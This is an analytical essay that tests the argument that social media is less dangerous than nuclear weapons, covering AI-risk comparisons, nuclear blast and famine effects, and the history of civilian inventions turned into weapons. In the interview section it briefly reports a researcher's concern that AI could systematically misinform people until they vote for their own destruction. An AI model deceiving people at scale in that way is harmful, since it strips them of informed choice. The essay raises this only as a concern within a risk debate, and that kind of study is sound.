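# Social media, nuclear weapons and the turning of civilian technology into weapons

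## What is the argument that social media is less dangerous than a weapon?

A common argument holds that social media is far less dangerous than nuclear weapons. Social media may do some harm, but nobody can use it to kill instantly, while a nuclear bomb can kill much of a city within moments.

People make this argument in discussion, usually briefly, and it seems to have no canonical published statement, so the premises below are a reconstruction. Writers have published closely related arguments, mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), but some of these use quite different measures of danger from the spoken version.

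### The terms

Social media means online services, such as Facebook, TikTok and X, on which users publish to one another and software ranks what each person sees. When somebody opens one, the software gathers a pool of posts, usually far more than anyone could read. It predicts how likely that person is to click on, watch, reply to or share each post, combines the predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Whatever the person does next becomes data for later predictions. The company decides what the score rewards, which affects whether a post reaches ten people or ten million, but no employee picks the individual posts. A social media service therefore sorts messages as well as carrying them, unlike a telephone line.

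A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Atomic physics, for example, led to both modern electronics and the atomic bomb. But an army's recruitment page is enough to make social media dual-use, so we can infer very little about how dangerous a technology is from the fact that it is dual-use.

Weaponisation is a narrower idea. It means deliberately using or adapting something to harm people when it was not made for that purpose. A driver who steers into a crowd to hurt people has weaponised the car, so weaponisation need not involve any change to the technology. Hitting a pedestrian by accident does not count, and neither does harm a company causes through carelessness, however great.

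Immediate lethality is the capacity to kill directly and within moments of use, without any further human decision. A bomb needs somebody to drop it, but after that nobody else has to do anything for the victims to die. Indirect harm can also be fast and fatal, but it reaches the victim through other people's later choices or through a damaged system. A false rumour that a medicine is poisonous can kill a child whose parents believe it and withhold the medicine. An attack on a power grid can kill patients in a hospital that loses electricity.

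Finally, human capability means people's ability to focus, remember, learn and judge, and to coordinate and make decisions together. A technology could weaken these abilities without killing anybody, and a count of deaths would not include that loss.

### The premises

With those terms in place, the argument looks like this:

1. A technology is dangerous to the extent that it can cause immediate lethal harm.
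2. Social media cannot cause immediate lethal harm.
3. A nuclear bomb can, on an enormous scale.
4. Therefore social media is far less dangerous than a nuclear bomb.

Anyone who accepts the first three lines has to accept the fourth, but the first premise, read literally, is too strong. If danger means only immediate lethality, then social media is no more dangerous than a teaspoon. Few people who make the argument believe that, and most concede at the start that social media does some harm.

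Read literally, the standard would also rank one loaded pistol as more dangerous than a pandemic, because the pistol has immediate lethality, while a virus takes days to kill and spreads partly through people's choices about whom to meet. Nobody would accept that ranking, so a defender needs some special reason to think the standard works for bombs and websites.

A more charitable version of the first premise is that immediate lethality counts for much more than any other kind of harm. This is reasonable, because victims of an instant attack cannot flee and nobody has time to notice and correct a mistake. But the conclusion then needs a further premise, that the indirect harm social media does, together with any damage to human capability, adds up to less than the danger from the bomb. That premise has to be tested against evidence, because social media's lack of immediate lethality doesn't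 establish it.

The word "dangerous" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the worst thing a technology could do, or to the harm one should expect from it over some period, given how likely each outcome is. The argument is most convincing in the first sense, because the worst case for a nuclear arsenal is so bad. People who worry about social media often have the second sense in mind, so the two sides can end up arguing about different questions.

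### Three claims inside the second premise

The second premise sounds too obvious to dispute, partly because people hear at least three different claims in it, and the most obvious one makes the others seem more plausible.

The most obvious claim is that social media cannot itself kill. A post consists of text, pictures or sound, and reading it does not burn or crush anybody. A counterexample would be a death that followed from using the service with no human decision in between. Examples are hard to think of. The nearest is probably a flashing image sent to a person with photosensitive epilepsy, which can set off a seizure within seconds. That is direct physical harm, but it is far less destructive than a bomb and works only against a small number of people. Riots and lynchings that began with a post are not evidence against the claim, because in every case people read something and then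 decided to attack.

A second claim is that social media cannot kill quickly. This is separate from the claim that it cannot kill directly, because an indirect cause can still act quickly. Suppose that a post accuses a named man of abducting children, that neighbours read it, and that a crowd kills him within the hour. The post did not itself kill him, because the neighbours made their own decisions, but it still led quickly to his death.

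Evidence against the second claim would need a record of the times, which is often easy to get, and a reason to think that the man would have lived without the post. That reason is much harder to find, since the neighbours might have heard the same rumour by telephone or wanted him dead already. Researchers need to estimate the attributable share, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without a given cause. One way to do this is a natural experiment, a study that uses an accident of circumstance in place of random assignment. For instance, if an outage cuts off one town but not a nearby one, researchers can compare the violence in the two.

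The third claim is that nobody will turn social media into a weapon. This claim is about what people will do with the technology, rather than what it can do. One well-documented case of someone deliberately using social media to harm people is enough to refute it. A defender would probably then make a weaker claim, such as that nobody will turn it into a weapon that matters much. Refuting that requires evidence of how many people the attackers harmed, how badly, and how much of that harm would have happened anyway. The history of other civilian inventions can help estimate how likely weaponisation is, but it cannot show that anybody has weaponised social media.

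The first claim, that posts cannot kill, gives very little support to the third, that social media will never serve as a weapon. Armies pay for plenty of equipment that kills nobody by itself, such as maps and radios, because it helps them harm an enemy by other means.

### The argument in print

Published comparisons with nuclear weapons multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and far more of them concern AI than social media. By March 2023 the analogy was familiar enough to be the title of an Atlantic article, *AI Is Like … Nuclear Weapons?* (Stern, 2023). In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) recall some of the questions policymakers were asking at the time, including whether people would use AI to spread disinformation rapidly and whether armies would use it to build "killer robots". A single comparison with the bomb has to cover both the indirect harm of disinformation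 and the immediate lethality of such weapons.

The philosopher Eisikovits (2023) ranks the dangers most clearly, in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, an essay that Fortune republished. The essay responds to a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eisikovits argued that AI was nowhere near able to do comparable damage. Nuclear weapons probably killed more than 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and COVID-19 killed almost seven million worldwide.

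This resembles the social media argument but uses a different standard. Eisikovits ranks dangers by the size of the damage, including economic disruption, mental illness and decades of public anxiety. One of the essay's two benchmarks is a pandemic, which did not kill immediately but killed, on these figures, more than thirty times as many people as the two bombs. A reader who accepts the essay's ranking therefore has a reason to reject the first premise of the social media argument.

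Eisikovits argued that AI could not do such damage because existing systems carried out specific tasks without broad judgement or planning, and because they lacked independent access to enough critical infrastructure. The first reason was based on the systems of 2023 and no longer holds, since AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. Any argument based on what a technology cannot do has the same weakness, because the technology may change.

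In the second half of the essay, Eisikovits says he thinks AI does pose an existential danger, in the philosophical sense that it can wear away abilities people regard as essential to being human. As people hand over decisions about whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch, they get less practice at judging and probably become worse at it. Recommendation software, which social media also uses to rank posts, leaves less room for the chance discoveries that people value. If ChatGPT puts an end to writing assignments, teachers lose a way of teaching critical thinking. Eisikovits offers no measurements for any of these effects, so they are plausible mechanisms, not findings. But they would be a serious harm, and he doesn't account for it when he ranks AI as less dangerous than nuclear weapons.

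Another argument for a similar conclusion starts from the number of people who can use a technology. If everyone can use it and humanity survives, it presumably doesn't let any one user kill most of humanity at once. Billions of people have social media accounts, and some of them would like to do terrible things, yet humanity is still here, so an ordinary account evidently doesn't give its owner the power to end humanity. This doesn't rule out smaller killings or slower harm. The argument also applies only to the parts of the service that everyone can use, such as posting. Very few people can change how the ranking software scores posts for a whole country, and the fact that ordinary users haven't ended humanity is poor evidence about what those few could do.

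*Today's AI Threat*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that nuclear winter is a better model for AI than the all-or-nothing picture of nuclear war, because its damage would spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would cause global cooling and crop failure. The paper's examples of disruption already under way include social media algorithms that increase polarisation.

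The argument might also appear in interviews with AI researchers. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers about the risks of advanced AI. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates drew 92 of them at random from submissions to two machine-learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Eleven of the 97 brought up the view that advanced AI is less dangerous than other large-scale risks, though this count is little guide to how many of the others would have agreed. Seventeen were more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI pursuing the wrong goals. These opinions are about AI, and it is unsurprising that the interviews did not focus on social media, given their format. Gates (2022) explained in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that the first eleven interviews published were built around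 reasons for concern about long-term risks from AI.

An anonymous computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* (2022) comes close to making this argument. The researcher thought society might collapse within fifty years, but that climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was much more likely than AI to be the cause. Climate change and pandemics do not kill immediately, so the ranking cannot be based on speed of killing. The researcher also named surveillance and military targeting as risks of AI, and said people could use such tools to kill or disenfranchise large numbers automatically. Someone can therefore rank a technology below nuclear war and still expect people to weaponise it.

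The machine-learning researcher David Duvenaud held a view that is much harder to reconcile with the first premise. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), Duvenaud's main concern was that AI would combine with existing structures of power and systematically misinform everyone, until people willingly voted for their own destruction. Duvenaud also wondered why people who work on AI safety don't talk more about runaway governments and social movements, which are "already pretty much as dangerous as they need to be" to ruin civilisation permanently, and gave the examples of the Soviet Union, North Korea and a Cultural Revolution that never ends. Such regimes kill people, often in great numbers, through the decisions of officials, informers and frightened neighbours, so nearly all of the harm is indirect.

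## What makes nuclear weapons dangerous, and which of those properties does social media lack?

The argument's third premise, that a nuclear bomb can immediately kill an enormous number of people, is true. But many victims die later, and in a large nuclear war immediate deaths might be a small minority of the total.

### How a nuclear explosion kills

A nuclear explosion releases heat, blast and radiation. The heat arrives first, because it travels at the speed of light. It burns exposed skin and, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), can start fires kilometres away. A blast wave follows within seconds and kills mainly by knocking buildings down onto people and hurling debris at them. People close to the explosion also receive a burst of radiation, which can kill them over the following days or weeks.

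Fires started by a nuclear explosion may merge into a firestorm, a huge fire that draws in wind from every side and can burn for hours. If the bomb explodes near the ground, it throws up pulverised debris that comes down as radioactive fallout, some of it nearby within a day. Survivors who received a lot of radiation have a higher risk of cancer for the rest of their lives.

Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, when the United States attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. A 1946 US study, which the writer Daniel Ford summarises, put the dead at Hiroshima at 66,000, including 45,000 on the first day and 19,000 over the next four months. Nearly a third of those counted therefore survived the first day.

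Nobody knows how many people the atomic bombs killed in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Wellerstein, 2020) found that published figures cluster around two estimates. The low estimate, about 110,000 deaths, comes from US government studies in the 1940s (70,000 at Hiroshima and 40,000 at Nagasaki). The high estimate, about 210,000, comes from Japanese and international scientists in the 1970s (140,000 at Hiroshima and 70,000 at Nagasaki).

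Estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki differ mainly because nobody is sure how many people were in the cities. The American teams estimated the share of people who died at each distance from the explosion, partly from school records, and then multiplied it by the population. Official population figures missed Korean forced labourers, commuters and others, whom later scientists tried to include. Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the low and high estimates. Eisikovits's figure of more than 200,000 is the high estimate. Almost all the estimates count only deaths in the first few months after the attacks, so they leave out deaths from later cancers.

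Geography also affected how many people died. UCLA's *Hiroshima and Nagasaki Death Toll* reports that more people died in Hiroshima because it lies on a flat delta, while mountain ridges shielded part of Nagasaki.

### Today's arsenals and the minutes to decide

Nine states had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were kept on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American.

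The total number of nuclear warheads fell slightly over the year because states are still dismantling old ones. But *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the usable stockpile about 130 warheads above the previous year's estimate, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising too.

A missile takes roughly thirty minutes to fly from Russia to the continental United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who can start nuclear war?*. Warning crews spend some of that time detecting the launch, checking it and reporting it, and a president who wants to fire back before the missiles land must also leave time for US missiles to launch. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2024) think this leaves the president less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat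 Initiative, a nonprofit, cites an upper limit of twelve minutes.

The United States has also received false warnings of nuclear attack several times, which is one reason some analysts want it to give up the option of launching so quickly. Warrior Maven's *Nuclear speed* points out that nobody can call back or destroy these missiles in flight, so a president who launched on a false warning could not undo the mistake.

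### Nuclear winter, step by step

Soot from burning cities could kill far more people than the explosions. The theory goes like this:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and some of the fires grow into firestorms.
2. Hot air above a firestorm carries black soot upwards. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.
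3. Sunlight warms the soot, which makes it rise further, and winds spread it around the world.
4. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools quickly and less rain falls.
5. Harvests fail in much of the world, including in countries that took no part in the war.
6. Governments stop exporting food in order to protect their own supplies, and people starve.

Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 provide some real-world support for the third step. Sunlight lifted their smoke high into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months. But those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest war that researchers usually model produces 5 million tonnes.

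In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers published widely cited estimates of the famine that several possible nuclear wars would cause. Three of those wars are below.

| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
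| United States and its allies, Russia and China, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, average temperatures over farmland fall by almost 15°C at the worst point, and the calories the world gets from its main crops fall by around 90% three to four years after the war. In the smallest war, those calories fall by 7%, which would still be the biggest drop since records began in 1961.

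The famine figures depend on assumptions about what people do. The team assumed that all international food trade stops, that people eat half the grain they now feed to animals, and that each country feeds as many people as it can keep alive and gives everyone else no food.

Most of the 255 million deaths in the table for the smallest war would probably come from decisions to stop exporting food, with the lost harvests adding to the problem. If countries shared food evenly after that war, there would be enough for everyone. In the team's model, stopping trade without a war would leave about 5% of the world's 2010 population, roughly 350 million people, without enough domestic food. The death toll in the table is lower because it assumes people eat some of the animals' grain. After the largest war, there would be far too little food however people shared it.

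The team left out some factors that would worsen the famine, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and others that would ease it, such as greenhouses and hardier crops. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the long-run toll depends crucially on such adaptations, including foods that people could produce when ordinary farming fails. Countries seem unlikely to be able to make all these changes by the second year, especially after losing much of their trade.

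Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on nuclear winter for decades, gives similar proportions in the abstract of a lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026). He thinks explosions could kill hundreds of millions, fallout about a tenth as many, and environmental change and social breakdown perhaps ten times as many. Toon was a member of the 2022 team, so his estimate isn't independent confirmation.

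The other slow harms of nuclear war seem small compared with famine. Soot and other emissions would also damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a small nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over the following century.

### How much soot would rise?

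Most of the scientific dispute is about the first two steps. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, modelled the smallest war in the table. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper part of the lower atmosphere, the climate effects were similar to those in earlier work. But when they simulated the fires themselves, these produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather removes it quickly. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

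The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues objected that the simulation had too little fuel, too much wind and too short a running time, and that it ignored the heat that water vapour releases when clouds form, which can push a plume much higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team answered the fuel objection with new simulations and defended its wind speed and running time. It agreed that cloud heat needed more research and that its simulated fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that firestorms were unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. Other researchers later found in simulations that moisture strongly affects how high soot rises, so the Los Alamos result probably understates the risk in cities where a firestorm forms.

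Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another weapons laboratory, found evidence for both sides of the debate. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), its researchers found no average global cooling if the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre of ground. With 16 grams, and 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and affected the climate for about four years, compared with eight to fifteen years in earlier models.

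Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling while weapons-laboratory scientists have mostly doubted it, and argues that institutional interests shape both positions. That may well be true, but Livermore, a weapons laboratory, also found cooling when there was enough fuel. Researchers could measure how much fuel modern cities contain and how it burns, but Toon says that nobody has yet measured the smoke from burning buildings.

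The US Congress asked the National Academies to review the whole question. Their committee did no modelling of its own and did not cover fallout. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the harvests, and is especially large for the fires and for how people would respond. According to Ross, the committee concluded that too much was unknown to say how a given war would affect the climate or society. It mostly avoided judging which studies were more credible.

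The committee also thought that many older studies had assumed unrealistically large wars. The largest scenario it suggested uses 2,000 warheads, less than half as many as the largest war in the table. The war in the table also uses more warheads than all nine nuclear-armed states had deployed in January 2026, though fewer than they had in their stockpiles. A United Nations scientific panel is reviewing the evidence again and expects to publish in 2027.

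### What this means for the first premise

In every war that the 2022 team modelled, famine puts at least nine times as many people at risk of death as the explosions kill. The famine deaths would come months or years later, through failed harvests and closed borders, so they are indirect harm as defined earlier. If immediate lethality is what makes a technology dangerous, these deaths count for little or nothing, and a war that starved five billion people would be hardly more dangerous than one that killed 360 million and starved nobody. I don't think many people who make the argument would accept this, so even nuclear weapons, their standard example, fit the first premise badly.

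If the doubts about soot are right, the bomb fits the premise better, because explosions and fires would then cause a larger share of the deaths. But Reisner and colleagues modelled only a small regional war, so their result doesn't show what a large one would do. And famine has causes other than soot. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could make food prices soar and water and power systems collapse far from any explosion.

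A defender could correctly reply that the slow deaths still begin with an explosion, but this changes the standard from immediate lethality to how quickly people lose the chance to prevent the harm. That seems like a better standard. A leader may decide within ten minutes, nobody can recall the missiles, and nobody knows how to remove soot from the stratosphere. By this standard, the bomb is still far worse than social media, even if its victims die slowly.

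### What has restrained the bomb

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. One reason is that bombs need fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), which is scarce and takes large, expensive facilities to make. Fission research began as ordinary physics, and much of the physics is public, but anyone who wants to build a bomb still needs the material.

The expense also helps keep nuclear weapons in the hands of states. Only nine have them, so each can watch the others and knows roughly whom to threaten. Deterrence depends on this, because a government that expects devastating retaliation has a strong reason not to attack, provided its victim would survive long enough to respond and know who was responsible. Nuclear winter might also discourage an attack, since even an attacker who escaped retaliation could starve. Deterrence is not reliable, though. It offers little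 protection against a false warning, and SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, said that the conflict between India and Pakistan challenged its logic.

International inspections make it harder for states to build nuclear bombs in secret. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let inspectors check their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a bomb, but most countries have kept to the treaty.

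Many governments and citizens also regard a nuclear attack as unacceptable whatever its military value, and in 2017 a large group of states without nuclear weapons adopted a treaty prohibiting the weapons. It is hard to say how much this norm has achieved, because deterrence and luck could also explain the decades without a nuclear attack.

### The bomb and social media compared

| | Nuclear bomb | Social media |
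|---|---|---|
| Speed | Kills from the first seconds, with further deaths over months or years | A post almost never kills by itself, but readers can act on it within hours |
| Deaths per use | Tens of thousands or more in a city | None for almost every post |
| Possible users | The leaders of nine states | Billions of account holders, and a few people who control the ranking software |
| Civilian value | Almost none | High, for conversation, news and trade |
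| Reversibility | Nobody can recall a missile or restore a city's dead | A company can delete a post or change its software, but copies, beliefs and any deaths remain |
| Ease of attribution | Usually clear what killed people near the explosion, and often who attacked | Often unclear who ran an account or whether a post caused the harm |
| Ease of control | Difficult, but helped by scarce material, few owners and inspection | Easy for a company to change its own service, but hard for outsiders to police billions of posts |

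The argument is right that nuclear weapons act far faster than social media and kill far more people per use, and mostly right that their harm is harder to reverse. But more people can use social media as a weapon, and it is harder to tell who is responsible. The comparison is mixed on control. A company can change its service overnight but may not want to, and hostile users don't need a scarce ingredient, as bomb makers do. Social media's civilian value offsets some of its harm, but it also means that a ban would sacrifice a great deal.

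The number of uses matters because the argument is based on comparing one bomb with one post. If users published a billion posts a day and one in ten million led to a death, both invented figures, there would be 100 deaths a day, and the total would pass the high estimate for Hiroshima and Nagasaki in under six years. The real rate could be far lower. Even at the invented rate, it would take about 145,000 years to match the 5.3 billion people at risk of starvation in the largest modelled war.

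## How did earlier civilian inventions become weapons?

Physicists began the research that led to nuclear bombs for reasons unconnected with war. By 1945 armies had also used a fertiliser process, a bleach, insecticide research, a farm tractor and the aeroplane to develop weapons. These six cases cannot show how often civilian inventions become weapons, because all six did, but they do show how it happens and how long it can take.

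### Fertiliser

Fertiliser and explosives are both made with nitrogen. Before the First World War, Germany got more than half of its nitrogen from Chile as saltpetre, a mineral used for both. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia, a nitrogen compound, using nitrogen from the air. Carl Bosch, of the chemical company BASF, turned Haber's method into an industrial process. The first factory opened at Oppau in 1913 to make fertiliser. BASF's *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant* credits the process with securing the food of billions of people today.

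War broke out less than a year after the Oppau factory opened. *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I* (Travis, 2015) notes that the process therefore had its first large-scale use in explosives. German commanders had expected a short war and badly underestimated how much nitrogen they would need. When Germany lost its supply of Chilean saltpetre, much of the push to expand production came from chemists. Emil Fischer pressed Bosch to start enlarging Oppau before the contracts were final, and Haber drafted a contract with BASF on the government's behalf in October 1914.

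BASF could keep making ammonia much as before, but it had to add equipment to turn the ammonia into nitric acid, which explosives makers needed. The government offered a subsidy of six million marks. By January 1916 Oppau was making 80 tonnes of ammonia a day, four times its earlier output.

Nobody can say how many deaths resulted from the synthesis of ammonia. Friedrich and James (2017), in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*, write that at least 10 million soldiers died in the war, many of them from high explosives. They argue that without synthetic ammonia Germany would have run out of saltpetre within months and quickly lost.

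Travis's history makes that less certain. Haber and Bosch's process supplied only about 2% of the nitrogen Germany used in 1913, though it ran for just the last four months of the year. The government also paid for a large expansion of a rival process, which made cyanamide. Without Oppau, Germany would probably have built more cyanamide works, but these needed a lot of electricity, and power shortages were already holding them back. So synthetic ammonia probably lengthened the war, though by an unknown amount.

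Diverting ammonia from fertiliser to explosives also did harm. *Bread and Bombs from Air*, published by KIT, the Karlsruhe university where Haber did the original work, attributes roughly 800,000 German deaths from malnutrition to the resulting fertiliser shortage and crop failures. That is probably too simple, because the British blockade also stopped food imports and the army took farm workers and horses, but the fertiliser shortage presumably caused some of the deaths.

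At the peace talks, France wanted to close the German ammonia plants. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process* recounts that Bosch saved them by warning of famine, but had to let France use the patent in return. France could not remove Germany's capacity to make explosives without also cutting off its fertiliser supply.

### Chlorine

Textile makers had used chlorine for bleaching since the late eighteenth century, and by 1914 the German dye industry used it in large quantities. That autumn, with the western front stuck in trench warfare, the German army began looking for chemicals that would drive enemy soldiers into the open. It tried a sneezing powder and then tear gas shells, and both failed.

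Haber then proposed chlorine, which is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. It was also cheap and plentiful, and according to *100 Years of Chemical Weapons* the army could take it without reducing production of ordinary weapons. The army could use the chlorine unaltered, but it needed cylinders, trained crews and the right wind. It called off seven attempts because the wind was wrong. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops finally released 150 tonnes along about 6 kilometres of front.

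Friedrich and James report about 1,000 deaths and 5,000 injuries from this attack, while ChemistryViews reports more than 1,100 deaths and 7,000 injuries. RFE/RL reports more than 6,000 deaths among French troops alone. That figure is so much higher than the other two that it may include the injured.

The attack opened a gap in the Allied line, but the German army had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. Britain copied the method at Loos that September, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, and both sides then developed more harmful gases and better masks. By the end of the war, gas had injured 1.3 million soldiers and killed about 90,000. Those deaths were less than 1% of all soldiers' deaths in the war, so Haber's fertiliser process may well have contributed to more deaths than his gas did.

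### Insecticides

In the 1930s Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides. Collaborative for Health and Environment's *Gerhard Schrader* says he hoped to help fight world hunger. On 23 December 1936 he made a compound, later called tabun, that was far too poisonous to use on farms. A spilled drop gave him a headache, constricted pupils and trouble breathing, according to the medical review *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*. Tabun was the first of the German nerve agents. Nerve agents and the related insecticides block an enzyme that both people and insects need to switch off nerve signals, so a search for one could lead to the other.

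The army learned of tabun through a 1935 decree that required companies to report inventions with military potential. Lockwood, who wrote a history of insects in warfare, describes how Schrader demonstrated tabun to military leaders in Berlin. They were impressed and gave him a new laboratory. In 1938 he discovered sarin, which army tests found to be ten times as toxic as tabun.

Germany built factories to make these chemicals and put them into shells and bombs. It produced at least 12,000 tonnes of tabun, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*. Germany never used tabun in battle, perhaps because Hitler feared that the Allies would respond in kind. But it forced concentration camp prisoners to work with the chemical at its Dyhernfurth factory, where accidents were frequent and sometimes fatal.

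Iraq was the first country to use a nerve agent in war, attacking Iranian forces with tabun in early 1984. *Advances in toxicology and medical treatment of chemical warfare nerve agents* places the attack at Majnoon Island in February and reports that more than 300 people died within half an hour. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Programs* dates the first use to March. By either date, about 47 years passed between Schrader's discovery and the first battlefield deaths. Germany had been making tabun in quantity since 1942, so most of that delay was due to governments' decisions.

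Insecticide research produced nerve agents again in the 1950s. Chemists in Sweden, Britain and Germany were studying compounds for farming and medicine. Their work led to the V series, a second family of military nerve agents.

Zyklon B was sold as a pesticide, and the German army and the SS bought it to rid barracks of lice. From 1941, the Nazis used it in gas chambers to murder far more than a million people, most of them Jews, according to BASF's *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B*.

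IG Farben, which then included BASF, owned 42.5% of the company that sold Zyklon B. BASF says that sales did not rise significantly after the mass murders at Auschwitz began, and that the company's supervisory board noticed nothing irregular. BASF has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right about sales, an outsider who had only the sales figures could not have told whether the gas was being used for delousing or mass murder.

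### The farm tractor

Wheeled tractors sank into soft ground, so in November 1904 the Californian manufacturer Benjamin Holt tested one that ran on tracks. When the First World War began, the British used tracked tractors to tow heavy artillery, according to Antonenko.

Ernest Swinton, a British army engineer, came up with the idea of a fighting vehicle. In July 1914 Hugh Marriott, a mining engineer who had seen a Holt tractor in Antwerp, wrote to him about it. The biographical article *Ernest Swinton* says that Marriott suggested the tractor only for transport, and that Swinton thought of the tank on 19 October, while driving through France. By then, trenches and machine guns were causing heavy casualties among soldiers advancing on foot.

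Swinton wanted a machine that could cross an eight-foot trench, climb a five-foot wall and carry guns behind armour. Farm and Dairy reports that army leaders were not interested, but Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, liked the idea. The first tanks therefore came out of a naval project. Its engineers tried two American tractors without success before a British maker of farm machinery built a design that worked.

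The finished tank had armour, guns and a crew of eight, so it was a much more thorough adaptation than the chlorine attack. The British planned to send 49 tanks into battle at Flers on 15 September 1916, but according to the National Army Museum most never got there, many because they broke down. Nobody seems to have counted the deaths caused by tanks, which would be hard to separate from those caused by the infantry and artillery that fought alongside.

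### The aeroplane

Orville and Wilbur Wright first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903 and soon saw a military market for it. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, Chanute (1905), an engineer and friend of the brothers, congratulated Wilbur on being ready to supply a flying machine for war "at once". Chanute regretted that the American government seemed content to let foreign governments use the invention first.

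The first bombing from an aeroplane took place on 1 November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. The Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti flew over enemy camps near Tripoli and threw out four small bombs by hand. There is no reliable record of any deaths. In August 1914, a German pilot dropped bombs on Paris and killed at least one civilian.

Gavotti's aeroplane needed no changes, but to bomb cities on a large scale, engineers had to build bigger aircraft with bomb racks and sights for aiming. Governments also had to become willing to bomb cities. Martin (2001) notes in *Militarised technology* that people considered aerial bombing outrageous before the Second World War, and that the destruction of the Spanish town of Guernica in 1937 caused great anguish. Both sides adopted aerial bombing during the war and gradually moved from military targets to civilian ones.

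German bombing killed more than 40,000 people in Britain in 1940 and 1941. Most estimates of deaths from the Allied bombing of Germany range from about 350,000 to 600,000. In a single night in March 1945, American incendiary bombs killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo, more than the low estimate of deaths at Hiroshima.

### Nuclear fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists could already break up atomic nuclei by firing particles at them, but most of the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released.

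Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, was in London when he read about the speech, and it annoyed him. He soon thought of a way round the problem. If each nucleus that absorbed a neutron released two, those could set off two more nuclei, then four, then eight. After about eighty doublings, the reaction would involve as many atoms as there are in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he saw that it might lead to a bomb. He did not yet know of any element that would behave this way.

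In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Within months Leo Szilard and others had shown that splitting it released extra neutrons. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped to write, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible.

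Some of the physicists and chemists involved had worked on weapons before. Friedrich and James list Hahn among the scientists in the gas units at Ypres, along with James Franck, who later worked on the Manhattan Project. They also quote the historian Fritz Stern, who called Haber's wartime institute "a kind of forerunner of the Manhattan Project". The institute had about 2,000 staff by the end of the war, and the Manhattan Project was roughly a hundred times larger.

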